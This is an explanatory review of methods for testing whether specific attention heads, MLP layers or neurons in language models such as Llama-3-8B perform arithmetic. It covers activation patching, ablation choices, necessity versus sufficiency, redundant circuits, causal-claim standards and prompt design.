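# Validating claims that part of a neural network performs arithmetic

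## Arithmetic circuits and the interventions used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers intervene on those parts while the network runs, switching one off or overwriting its value to see how this affects the answer. Simple arithmetic has become a common test case because each problem has one right answer and a short script can generate thousands of problems. The network also cannot copy the answer from the question, which is part of the reason Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) give for choosing arithmetic in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*.

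Such studies typically end with a localisation claim, which is a claim that a given computation happens in a named component. "Component" here means any part of a network that one can intervene on, whether an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, a subspace or a connection between parts. Many parts of a network will affect the answer if damaged badly enough, so an effect alone is weak evidence that the part adds or multiplies anything.

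### One prompt, from text to answer

When Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, receives the prompt "34+52=", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3-8B has a token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000 (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*), so the prompt becomes the four tokens 34, +, 52 and =. The answer, 86, is also a single token, so the model has to produce it in one step, without writing down intermediate results.

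The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector passes up through the layers at its own position. Each layer adds something to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, the state at position t after layer l is

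h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where a is what the layer's attention adds and m is what its MLP adds.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads (Llama 2 7B, an older related model, has 32 in each of its 32 layers). For the "=" position, each head computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, then adds a transformed weighted sum of the information at those positions to the stream at "=". A head with most of its weight on "52" can therefore bring the second operand to the end of the prompt. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within one position and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the stream. Since the model predicts the next token from the last position alone, any information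 it uses to produce 86 must reach the "=" position.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "=" into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Logits have no natural zero: add 1 to all of them and the prediction stays the same. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

p(86) = exp(z₈₆) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where z₈₆ is the logit of the token 86 and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of p, and its unit is the nat. If the model gives 86 a probability of 0.90, the log-probability is −0.11 nats. An intervention that halves the probability to 0.45 costs 0.69 nats, and so does one that takes it from 0.02 to 0.01. The scale matters when one compares components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit: the probability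 may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending only on where it stood before.

### Patching and ablation

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the subgraph through which task-relevant information flows. The full graph is the network, with heads, MLPs or neurons as nodes and edges that carry one node's output to another's input. Nikankin and colleagues add that the circuit should be minimal, though Heimersheim and Nanda concede that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

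Researchers usually look for circuits with activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one chosen respect and so have different answers. For example, the clean prompt might be "34+52=" (86) and the corrupted prompt "34+21=" (55). The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations. She then runs it on the clean prompt, overwrites one activation, such as the output of the layer-18 MLP at the "=", with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If probability moves from 86 towards 55, then the output of that MLP depends on the second operand and the later layers use it. She repeats this for every component at every position and plots the size of each effect on a heat map of layers against positions.

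One can also patch from the clean run into the corrupted one and check whether the model answers 86 again. This tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, whereas patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the component is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

A patch finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. "34+52=" and "34+21=" are both additions, so a component that only registers the plus sign has the same activation in both runs, and swapping the two changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt is "40+46=", which also makes 86, patching should no longer detect components that hold only the result, but should still detect those that carry the operands. Finding components that depend on the operator requires changing the operator. The running example doesn't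 work for this because 34−52 is negative and 34×52 is 1,768, and neither is a single token in Llama-3-8B. The pair "52+34=" and "52−34=" does work.

Ablation replaces the component's activation with a value that carries no information about the question at hand. Three kinds are common, illustrated here with the layer-18 MLP at "=". Zero ablation sets the MLP's output to a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the MLP's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation inserts the output from another prompt drawn at random, such as "7+61=", and repeats this over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations. Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one is a resample ablation in which the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately.

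Zero ablation removes everything a component outputs, including whatever is the same on every prompt, and the later layers may never have received such an input in training. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the prompts they draw on, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). An MLP ablated with its mean over addition prompts may therefore still pass on the information that the problem is an addition. Averaging over all four operations blurs that information too.

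### What the studies report

Studies since 2023 broadly agree that attention carries the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the middle and later part of the network produce the result. Stolfo and colleagues first reported this in GPT-J and three other models, and Nikankin and colleagues found the same layout in Llama-3-8B before analyzing it at the level of single neurons. Zhang and colleagues reported that fewer than 5% of the attention heads in Llama 2 models mattered much, and that accuracy fell by around 70% when they knocked out the key heads and MLPs. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) blocked each position in Llama-3-8B from receiving information about the other tokens for nearly half the network, then let the last position attend to the others in just two layers (15 and 16, counting from zero). On sums of three numbers, the restricted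 model still got 99.5% of the answers that the full model gets right. For two-number multiplication the figure was 71%, so the scheme fits some operations better than others. Bertolazzi and colleagues also place the calculation in the higher layers, in four smaller models. The most precise location comes from a preprint, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B to the MLP of layer 18 and to 28 of its neurons, about 0.2% of that layer. The evidence for this agreement is narrow, since much of the work uses one family of models and most of it uses answers that fit in a single token.

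### What a bright spot may mean

Suppose the heat map for "34+52=" has a bright spot at the layer-18 MLP above the "=". This MLP may do the addition, but there are several more mundane explanations for the bright spot.

Ablating a component may hurt performance simply by disrupting the rest of the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement value deletes information that later layers need and can also insert false or inconsistent information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm, arguing that any harm beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. They tested this on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as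 resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. If their argument is right, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component on this task comes from spoofing rather than from the loss of information. The result covers only one model and one non-arithmetic task, but it gives reason to doubt that an MLP supplies information needed for a sum just because the correct answer disappears when the MLP is zeroed.

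A component can also matter because the answer passes through it. Yan (2026), in the preprint *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, ran Llama-3-8B on pairs of additions with three-digit results and overwrote the whole residual stream at the last position with the state from the other prompt. This never produced the other prompt's sum up to layer 16, but did so every time from layer 17 to layer 32. These results don't show that each of the last sixteen layers performs the addition, because once the sum is in the stream, every later layer inherits it. Similarly, the heads that bring the operands 34 and 52 to the end of the prompt are necessary for the sum but do no arithmetic themselves.

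The operator is another source of confusion. Zhang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts by changing sentences like "42 plus 34 is equal to" into "42 nothing 34 is equal to". This removes the calculation and keeps the grammar, as intended. But a head that only carries the word "plus" forward could show an effect under this swap, just as an MLP that computes 76 could. Zhang and colleagues found that their key heads attend strongly to operands and operators, and they attribute the calculation to the MLPs.

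After computing a result, the model must still convert it into the right token. Feucht and colleagues show that this step can be separate from the arithmetic. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it first computes the ordinary sum 6+8=14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When they copied part of the layer-18 state from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 (or sometimes 114). Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The layers that convert 14 into February are necessary for the right answer but don't do the addition. Ablation is more likely than an operand swap to make a component look arithmetic when it is only necessary for the output. For example, zeroing a component that raises the logits of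 all number tokens will hurt performance on "34+52=", but a swap between two additions leaves that component's activation unchanged and so doesn't flag it.

### The ladder of claims

Huang (2026), in the preprint *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. For arithmetic, it helps to drop correlation and make comparison with other components a separate level, which gives the following claims.

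1. One can read the answer from the component's activation.
2. Intervening on the component changes the answer.
3. It changes the answer more than intervening on comparable components does.
4. It does so for this operation in particular, say for addition and not equally for subtraction.
5. The component performs a stated computation, such as adding the units digits of the two operands.

People easily mistake a component from which the answer can be read for one that the model needs. A common way to read an answer is the logit lens, which applies the final unembedding to an activation from the middle of the network and checks which token ranks highest. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a preprint, ranks one head in layer 28 first among the late heads by this test. The correct answer is the head's top token in 22% of cases and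 among its top three in 46%. Removing the head left accuracy at 1.000. The head attends mostly to the marker that opens the text and to signs such as "=", with only about a tenth of its attention on the operands. These results suggest that the model does not depend on the head to give the answer, although accuracy would not register a loss of confidence that kept the right token on top.

*Sketchpad* (2026), a preprint about a small vision-language model with an add-on trained for arithmetic, goes one step further up. By the logit lens, the correct output settles on top at a median depth of 19 layers for addition and 20 for multiplication. The study then tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. It took the average state for the current output a and the average state for a different output a′, and shifted the model's state by the difference:

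h ← h + μ(a′) − μ(a)

After depth 20, the shift changed the output to a′ in 79 of 80 addition steps and in all 80 multiplication steps. At any depth up to 15, it changed none. Here the model uses the same information that can be read from its activations. Because the shift acts on the whole residual stream, it shows by what depth the output is determined, but not which heads or neurons determine it.

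Huang's own experiment convincingly separates the chosen heads from random ones, but gives only weak evidence that they are particular to the task. On a word-copying task, the five highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small had a mean effect of 0.412 nats on fresh examples, against 0.029 nats for randomly drawn heads. To test whether the heads were particular to copying, Huang then compared their effect on copying with their effect on addition problems. By this measure, their advantage over random heads was slight, and it shrank further in a larger rerun. Some of the 0.412 nats may therefore be general disruption. The size of any such gap also depends on choices that papers often leave unstated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a preprint on an image model, lists these as the replacement value, the measure and the reference distribution.

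The strongest claim requires an account of what goes into the component and what comes out, which a heat map cannot give. *Assign and Add* (2026), a preprint on a small transformer that performs modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), provides a simple example. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, fail to predict the model's output from the state just before the second-layer MLP but succeed just after it. Feucht and colleagues found a similar contrast by intervening in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months, weekdays and hours. When they replaced either input separately just before the layer-18 MLP, the model gave the answer matching the new input more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for replacing the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and replacing the result worked instead. Two inputs go in and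 their combination comes out, which would not happen if the MLP only passed information along. Separate tests are needed to establish whether the MLP combines them by the method the preprint describes.

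## Necessary and sufficient components

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. These definitions come from an appendix to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Nobody can test them as they stand, because they don't specify what counts as the behaviour, which prompts to use, what to put in place of the missing activations, or what the rest of the network does in the meantime.

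### What the one-line definitions leave out

Suppose that in a small circuit for "34+52=", attention head A brings the 34 to the "=" position, head B brings the 52, and an MLP, C, adds the two. The model needs A to answer 86, but not just to answer with some number, because C would still add whatever it received.

The choice of prompts can change whether A appears necessary. If every test prompt starts with 34, A's average output over those prompts is the same as its output on each of them, so mean ablation changes nothing and A looks unnecessary. The result also depends on the replacement value. Inserting A's activation from "34+21=" leaves the answer at 86, while inserting its activation from "20+41=" changes the answer to 72. Projects use different kinds of ablation, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), so anyone who claims that a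 component is necessary has to say which kind they used.

The state of the other components is the easiest of the four to forget. Some components are dispensable only while another one works, so a claim that component A is necessary is neither true nor false unless it specifies the state of the others.

In the survey's chapter on circuits, Barez and colleagues give fuller versions. With M for average performance over a stated set of prompts, they are

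necessity(S) = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(full model)

sufficiency(S) = M(everything except S replaced) / M(full model)

These ratios only make sense for a measure with a true zero, such as accuracy or probability. If an ablation halves the probability of 86 from 0.90 to 0.45, the necessity score is 0.5. Computed from the log-probabilities of the same two runs, it is −6.6. (Faithfulness, the usual score for keep-only tests, avoids this by measuring from a floor.)

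### Two toy circuits

We can call the circuit above the both-circuit, because it needs both A and B to produce 86. A hypothetical either-circuit has two neurons, also called A and B, that fire on "34+52=" and are silent on "20+41=". Each adds enough to the logit of 86 to make it the top token, even if the other doesn't fire.

For both circuits, the clean prompt is "34+52=" and the corrupted prompt is "20+41=", whose answer is 61. The knockout and keep-only tests use an average as the replacement. This average corresponds to an operand of 50 for a head and is nearly zero for a neuron that rarely fires.

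| Test of A | Both-circuit answers | Either-circuit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knock out A | 50+52 = 102 | 86 |
| Keep only A, replacing B | 34+50 = 84 | 86 |
| Patch corrupted A into the clean run | 20+52 = 72 | 86 |
| Patch clean A into the corrupted run | 34+41 = 75 | 86 |

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from the corrupted run into the clean run "noising" and the reverse "denoising". Noising A breaks the both-circuit, so the model needs A there. Noising A doesn't change the either-circuit's answer, because B still supplies it, so a researcher who only patched into clean runs would conclude that neither neuron matters. Denoising A changes the either-circuit's answer from 61 to 86. In the both-circuit it doesn't restore 86, because the other operand is still wrong, so a researcher who only patched into corrupted runs would miss both heads.

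She would still find C. Its saved output already contains 86, so copying that output into the corrupted run restores the answer. But C computed that output in a run where both heads worked normally. If she ran a keep-only test on C instead, replacing the heads and letting C add whatever it received, the answer would be 50+50=100. The two tests of sufficiency disagree about C, and papers do not always distinguish them. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as only S being active, yet in the same appendix they propose testing it by patching clean S into a corrupted run. Patching is a much weaker test when the component is late in the network.

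When A is denoised, the model answers 75 in the table. This is 34+41, which is what one would expect if A carries the first operand. Recording the model's actual answer reveals this in the same run, whereas scoring only whether the model answers 86 would suggest that denoising A did nothing.

Papers use the labels "necessary" and "sufficient" inconsistently. A figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) associates "sufficient" and OR logic with patching corrupted activations into a clean run, and "necessary" and AND logic with patching clean activations into a corrupted run. This reverses Heimersheim and Nanda's usage. The caption makes sense if it describes the components left unpatched, since if corrupting A does no harm, the remaining components were sufficient. But if a paper reports only that "patching showed necessity", readers can't tell which experiment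 it ran unless it also says which run received the patch.

When only two components, A and B, are involved, patching corrupted A into the clean run produces the same state as patching clean B into the corrupted run. In both cases, A is corrupted and B is clean. A is therefore necessary exactly when B is not sufficient.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat circuits as combinations of logic gates. They prove that, for gates that feed directly into the output, noising recovers AND gates in full but not OR gates, while denoising does the opposite. They therefore run both, assigning connections found only by noising to AND gates and those found only by denoising to OR gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, because otherwise an ordinary contribution may pass one threshold but not the other and be mistaken for part of a gate.

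### Many small contributions

Often no single component determines the answer. For example, ten neurons might each raise the logit of 86 by 1 in a model where 86 would otherwise trail the best rival token by 6.5. With all ten, 86 leads by 3.5. It still leads by 2.5 if any one neuron is removed, but trails by 5.5 if only one is kept. Measured by accuracy, no single neuron is necessary or sufficient, even though the model would not answer 86 without the group.

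If the researcher removes the ten neurons one after another, accuracy holds for three removals and collapses at the fourth. The fourth neuron removed then appears to be the one that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors and recommend continuous measures when searching for components, though they accept accuracy for confirming a finished circuit. Each removal from the clean run lowers the logit by 1, and each patch into a corrupted run, where the neurons are inactive, raises it by 1, so either removing or patching reveals all ten. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement an ADDER gate and also find that either method recovers it.

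Whether a circuit counts as an either-circuit also depends on the measure. Suppose that 86 trails by 3 logits without the two neurons and that each neuron adds 5. Removing one neuron shrinks the lead from 7 to 2. Accuracy doesn't change, which suggests an either-circuit, but a logit measure would show the loss. If 86 trailed by 7 instead, the same two neurons would look like a both-circuit, because 86 would still trail by 2 with only one of them. Claims that a model has redundant arithmetic neurons, or that it needs every one of them, may therefore reflect where the threshold lies more than how the neurons interact.

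A true either-circuit would exist if a later neuron responded fully to A or B alone, and no more strongly to both. Removing only one of them would then show no effect, whatever scale is used to measure it. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, come close to this, but they usually compensate only partly.

### Why neither property singles out a circuit

Showing that a component is necessary for arithmetic does not show that it performs arithmetic. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising correctly flags the head and the neuron, but it also flags the embeddings of both words, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has run. Similarly, overwriting the embedding of 34 in an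 arithmetic prompt changes the question the model receives, so the model will fail to add 34, subtract it, or name the country whose dialling code it is. The embedding passes the knockout test for every task that depends on the number, but it is not an addition circuit.

Larger sets of components pass tests of necessity and sufficiency more easily. If ablating a set breaks the behaviour, ablating a larger set that contains it will normally break it too, unless the added components work against the right answer. Keep-only tests likewise get easier to pass as the set grows. The whole network is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a result means little unless we know the size of the set. Heimersheim and Nanda say that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

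Another problem with sufficiency is that several different circuits can each be sufficient. In the either-circuit, A and B are each sufficient on their own. An automated search that deletes one component at a time, as long as the deletion does no harm, will return B if it tries A first and A if it tries B first. Both results are correct and equally small. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest circuit that best preserves the model's output needs every connection of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one connection from each OR gate, and any one will do. A model with ten two-way OR gates would thus have 1,024 equally small circuits for the same task.

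Many different sets of neurons can also be sufficient when each neuron contributes only a little. In the ten-neuron example, any seven neurons are enough to keep 86 as the top answer, and there are 120 ways to choose seven. Two teams could publish circuits that share only four neurons and both be right. A keep-only test can therefore support the claim that a set of neurons is a circuit for addition, but it cannot show that the set is the only one.

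One can narrow the choice by also requiring that removing the circuit destroy the behaviour, a property called completeness. In the either-circuit, this forces the search to return both neurons. But completeness alone is not enough for a both-circuit, because removing one head breaks it and the search may leave out the other. Chen and colleagues found that only a circuit that meets both requirements is guaranteed to contain every connection of every gate.

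Ablating components in pairs would directly expose a circuit in which either of two components is enough, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama 2 7B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, not counting MLP neurons. Barez and colleagues write that in practice a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, partly because of redundant pathways.

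### Can patching show that a component is necessary?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that activation patching can show that a component is sufficient to change a behaviour, but not that it is necessary. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above. The lowest rung covers whether two things occur together, the middle rung covers what happens on average when someone intervenes, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

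They argue that when a patching experiment replaces the activations of a set S and the model's average output changes, this establishes that intervening on S is enough to shift the output. Researchers who then call S "the mechanism" are also claiming that the output would have been different without S and that no other set would have served. The experiment establishes neither claim, because other pathways may be equally sufficient. On this view, necessity belongs on the top rung of the causal ladder and requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed.

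The either-circuit supports Joshi and colleagues' position. Patching clean A into the corrupted run restores 86, but it would be wrong to conclude that A is the mechanism, since the model can do without it. The both-circuit is harder to reconcile with their position. Patching corrupted A into the clean run changes the output from 86 to 72, which looks like direct evidence that the model needs A. Joshi and colleagues can call this "sufficient" only because they use the word for an intervention that is enough to change the output, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use it for a component that is enough to restore the behaviour. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference.

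The remaining objection is that a counterfactual requires more than the swap. Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual starts by inferring the unobserved background facts of the case. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can rerun a patient's illness. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling has no comparable hidden facts, so the researcher can rerun "34+52=" with only A changed and read off the answer. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question when patching in transformers coincides with a genuine counterfactual.

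Two of their requirements do matter for arithmetic. An average effect can come from half the prompts while the other half never needed the component, so a claim about individual sums requires results for individual sums. The researcher must also decide what stays fixed. In one version of the either-circuit, B is silent in the ordinary run and fires only when A fails. Removing A does no harm if B is free to respond, but if the researcher holds B silent, as it was in the ordinary run, the network no longer outputs 86. A is therefore necessary in the sense that this particular answer came through it, but not in the sense that the network needs it.

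Noising can therefore show necessity if the claim specifies the behaviour, the prompts, the replacement value and the treatment of the other components, but it can't show uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues come close to accepting this when they endorse testing in both directions as a practical step, although their coding scheme counts the word "necessary" after an ablation as an overstatement.

Joshi and colleagues applied that scheme in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported; a more lenient coding gave 47%. A language model did the main annotation with human oversight. When seven models repeated the classification under a fixed procedure, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The scheme also treats the common verb "encodes" inconsistently, since the codebook places it on the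 top rung and the checklist for authors places it on the bottom one. The study gives reason to watch the wording of abstracts, but the 53.5% figure is uncertain, and Joshi and colleagues caution against reading it as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

### What authors leave unstated

Lin and Liu (2026), in the preprint *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, put the problem in terms borrowed from econometrics. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a causal conclusion follows from the data. They list three for activation patching:

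- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not wake up a dormant parallel circuit.
- The measure captures the property of interest.

In the toy circuits, a search that returns only one neuron of the either-circuit violates the first of these, a neuron B that fires only when A fails violates the second, and accuracy violates the third in the ten-neuron example.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None ran a test that could have falsified an assumption, though three offered a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it answered the causal question, and three more did so in part. The other two, both methodological critiques, distinguished the score from the causal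 question.

One person coded the ten hand-picked papers, and none is mainly about arithmetic, so the counts illustrate a habit without measuring how common it is. An extension to 30 papers adds less than it seems to, partly because its two coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They again found no dedicated section in any paper, but such a section could hardly appear in that material. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements, and agreed only modestly on that judgement (Cohen's kappa 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

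The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in the main text. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a checklist filled in as a formality.

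Researchers who claim that head A is necessary for adding two numbers could usefully disclose the basis for the claim in a few sentences. They would say that the claim is causal and rests on patching A with activations from prompts that have a different first operand. They would also say that they assume no other head carries that operand or starts to do so when A fails, and that they checked this by patching A together with each of the other heads that attend to the operand. If a backup head were found later, they could claim only that A normally carries the operand.

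## Designing the prompts, the intervention and the measure

Before testing a component, a researcher has to choose which prompts to compare, which activation to overwrite and how to measure the effect. A poor choice of any of these can make a component appear to do arithmetic when it doesn't, or hide one that does.

### Changing an operand or the operator

Take "52+34=", which makes 86. Changing an operand might give "21+34=" (55), while changing the operator gives "52−34=" (18).

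Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Changing an operand therefore misses a head that only carries the plus sign, and changing the operator misses a head that only carries an operand, such as 52. Both experiments find the MLP that adds, but they also find later layers that pass the sum along, because both changes alter the result. Neither change isolates the calculation, so a component that responds to both may only be handling the finished answer.

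Changing the operands while keeping the result the same helps to separate information about the operands from information about the result. Stolfo and colleagues used pairs such as "the sum of 25 and 7" and "the sum of 14 and 18", which both make 32. They measured the share of the total MLP effect in GPT-J that came from MLPs in the second half of the model at the last position, taking logarithms so that a few huge effects didn't swamp the rest. The share fell from 40.2% when the result changed to 4.4% when it stayed the same, and it also fell sharply in three other models. Attention had its largest effect at layer 13 in both conditions, as one would expect if it carries operands. This is good evidence that the late MLPs hold information about the result, though a component that only passed the result on would behave in the same way. Swapping the operator has no such control, because the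 same two numbers usually give different results under different operations.

The choice of which token to change also affects which components patching finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", patching found at most one of the three. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most of their measures found all three, but the results no longer included the heads that keep the model from repeating "John". Someone studying arithmetic would do well to change the first operand, the second operand and the operator in separate experiments.

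Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda advise replacing those tokens with similar ones instead where possible, because noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data. In the name task, the three copying heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they split it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so the noise disturbed the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda also repeated Stolfo and colleagues' experiment on GPT-J. For addition and subtraction, replacing the operands gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, but for multiplication the two methods gave about equally sharp peaks. On factual questions, noise gave the sharper peaks. The corruption method can therefore create an apparent difference between two operations.

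Both teams put two solved problems before each question to raise the model's accuracy. In Stolfo and colleagues' prompts, these examples use the same operation as the question. The examples are therefore a second source of information about the operation, and patching only the operator token in the last line leaves that source unchanged.

### Numbers that take several tokens

In the preprint *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose three Llama 3 models because the models' tokenizer encodes every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues give the upper limit as 1,000, so anyone using 1,000 should check how it is tokenized. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into digits, so Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the subtraction task in their preprint *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* only on Llama-3.1-8B.

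A model that writes one digit at a time answers "34+52=" with an 8 and then a 6, so a measurement at the "=" tests only its prediction of the 8. If the corrupted prompt were "34+50=" (84), patching a component that represented the entire sum would change nothing at that position, because both answers begin with 8. Conversely, a component that computed only the tens digit could be mistaken for the whole addition circuit.

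One can include the 6 by appending the correct 8 to the prompt and measuring the prediction that follows. Huang does this for answers of any length and adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. Huang also discards examples in which adding the answer changes how the tokenizer splits the question, because the model would then read different tokens from those in the question alone.

The more common solution is to restrict the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 300 for GPT-J, but only single-digit results for the original LLaMA, which splits numbers into digits. Zhang and Nanda drew operands up to 250 for addition and subtraction, but only up to 23 for multiplication, whose results grow much faster. When ranges differ between operations, a component that responds to large operands can look specific to addition. Using operands up to 23 for every operation avoids this problem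 but limits the study to small sums.

Division poses a further difficulty because few different quotients are available. Naganna and colleagues had only about 96 distinct answers for division problems written in symbols, and they advise caution in interpreting them. When a few small quotients recur, a component that simply makes small numbers more likely can appear to divide.

### Leaving out the prompts a model gets wrong

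Zhang and Nanda, like Naganna and colleagues, kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes sense for studying how the model gets arithmetic right, since an intervention can't disrupt a correct calculation that never happened. But the filter also changes the sample, possibly more for some operations than for others. In Stolfo and colleagues' tests, GPT-J answered 82.8% of multiplication problems correctly and 40.8% of division problems. If the model must answer both prompts in a pair correctly, and success on one is independent of success on the other, about 69% of multiplication pairs remain but only 17% of division pairs. The remaining division problems may be unusually easy, in which case a comparison of the two operations would set most of the multiplication pairs against a small, easier subset of the division pairs.

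A model's mistakes also help show how it works. On the name task, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested four circuits by replacing everything outside them with averages. The circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. A study that keeps only the prompts the model answers correctly can make claims only about correct answers, and it should report how many prompts it discarded for each operation. The discarded prompts can later be used as test cases.

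### Where the ablation takes place

Researchers intervene through a hook, a short piece of code that reads or changes an activation while the model runs. A hook in the wrong place removes something other than the component named in the paper. Huang found this error in an existing program for ablating the attention heads of GPT-2 small.

1. Each of the twelve heads computes a vector of 64 numbers.
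2. The layer joins these vectors end to end. The first 64 of the resulting 768 numbers belong to head 1, the next 64 to head 2, and so on.
3. The layer multiplies the joined vector by a matrix, the output projection. This again gives 768 numbers, but each is now a weighted sum that can draw on all twelve heads.
4. The layer adds the result to the residual stream.

Removing head 1 requires setting its 64 numbers to zero after step 2. The faulty program set the first 64 numbers to zero after step 3, when those numbers no longer belonged to any one head.

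Removing a head has a different effect from zeroing one of the layer's outputs after the projection. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers 3 and 2, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, (5, 1). Removing the first head gives (2, −2). Setting the first output to zero gives (0, 1), which deletes part of the second head's contribution and keeps part of the first's.

Huang used both methods to measure the effect of all 144 heads on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two sets of effects barely correlated (r = 0.057), and the five heads with the largest effects under one method were all different from the top five under the other. Two lists of five heads drawn at random from the 144 would have no overlap 84% of the time, so by this measure the faulty method did no better than chance. The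 correlation was also close to zero in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model.

The mistake is easy to miss because the program runs normally and the model's output does change. Huang's tests catch it by checking that the hook sets all of the chosen head's numbers, and no others, to zero at the input to the projection. They also check that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. These tests take seconds and apply to any transformer that combines its heads in this way.

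Studies also intervene at different positions in the MLP. Naganna and colleagues intervene on neurons before the MLP's last matrix, where each neuron still has its own value. Stolfo and colleagues use "neuron" for each of the 4,096 values that GPT-J's MLP outputs, which can each combine contributions from many neurons in the first sense. Patching these values is legitimate, and Stolfo and colleagues define the term, but readers can't compare neuron counts between the two studies.

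Patching several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, when Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once, the peak was respectively 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. They recommend starting with single layers. A peak from a ten-layer window reflects the joint effect of all ten layers, so it can't be attributed to the middle one alone.

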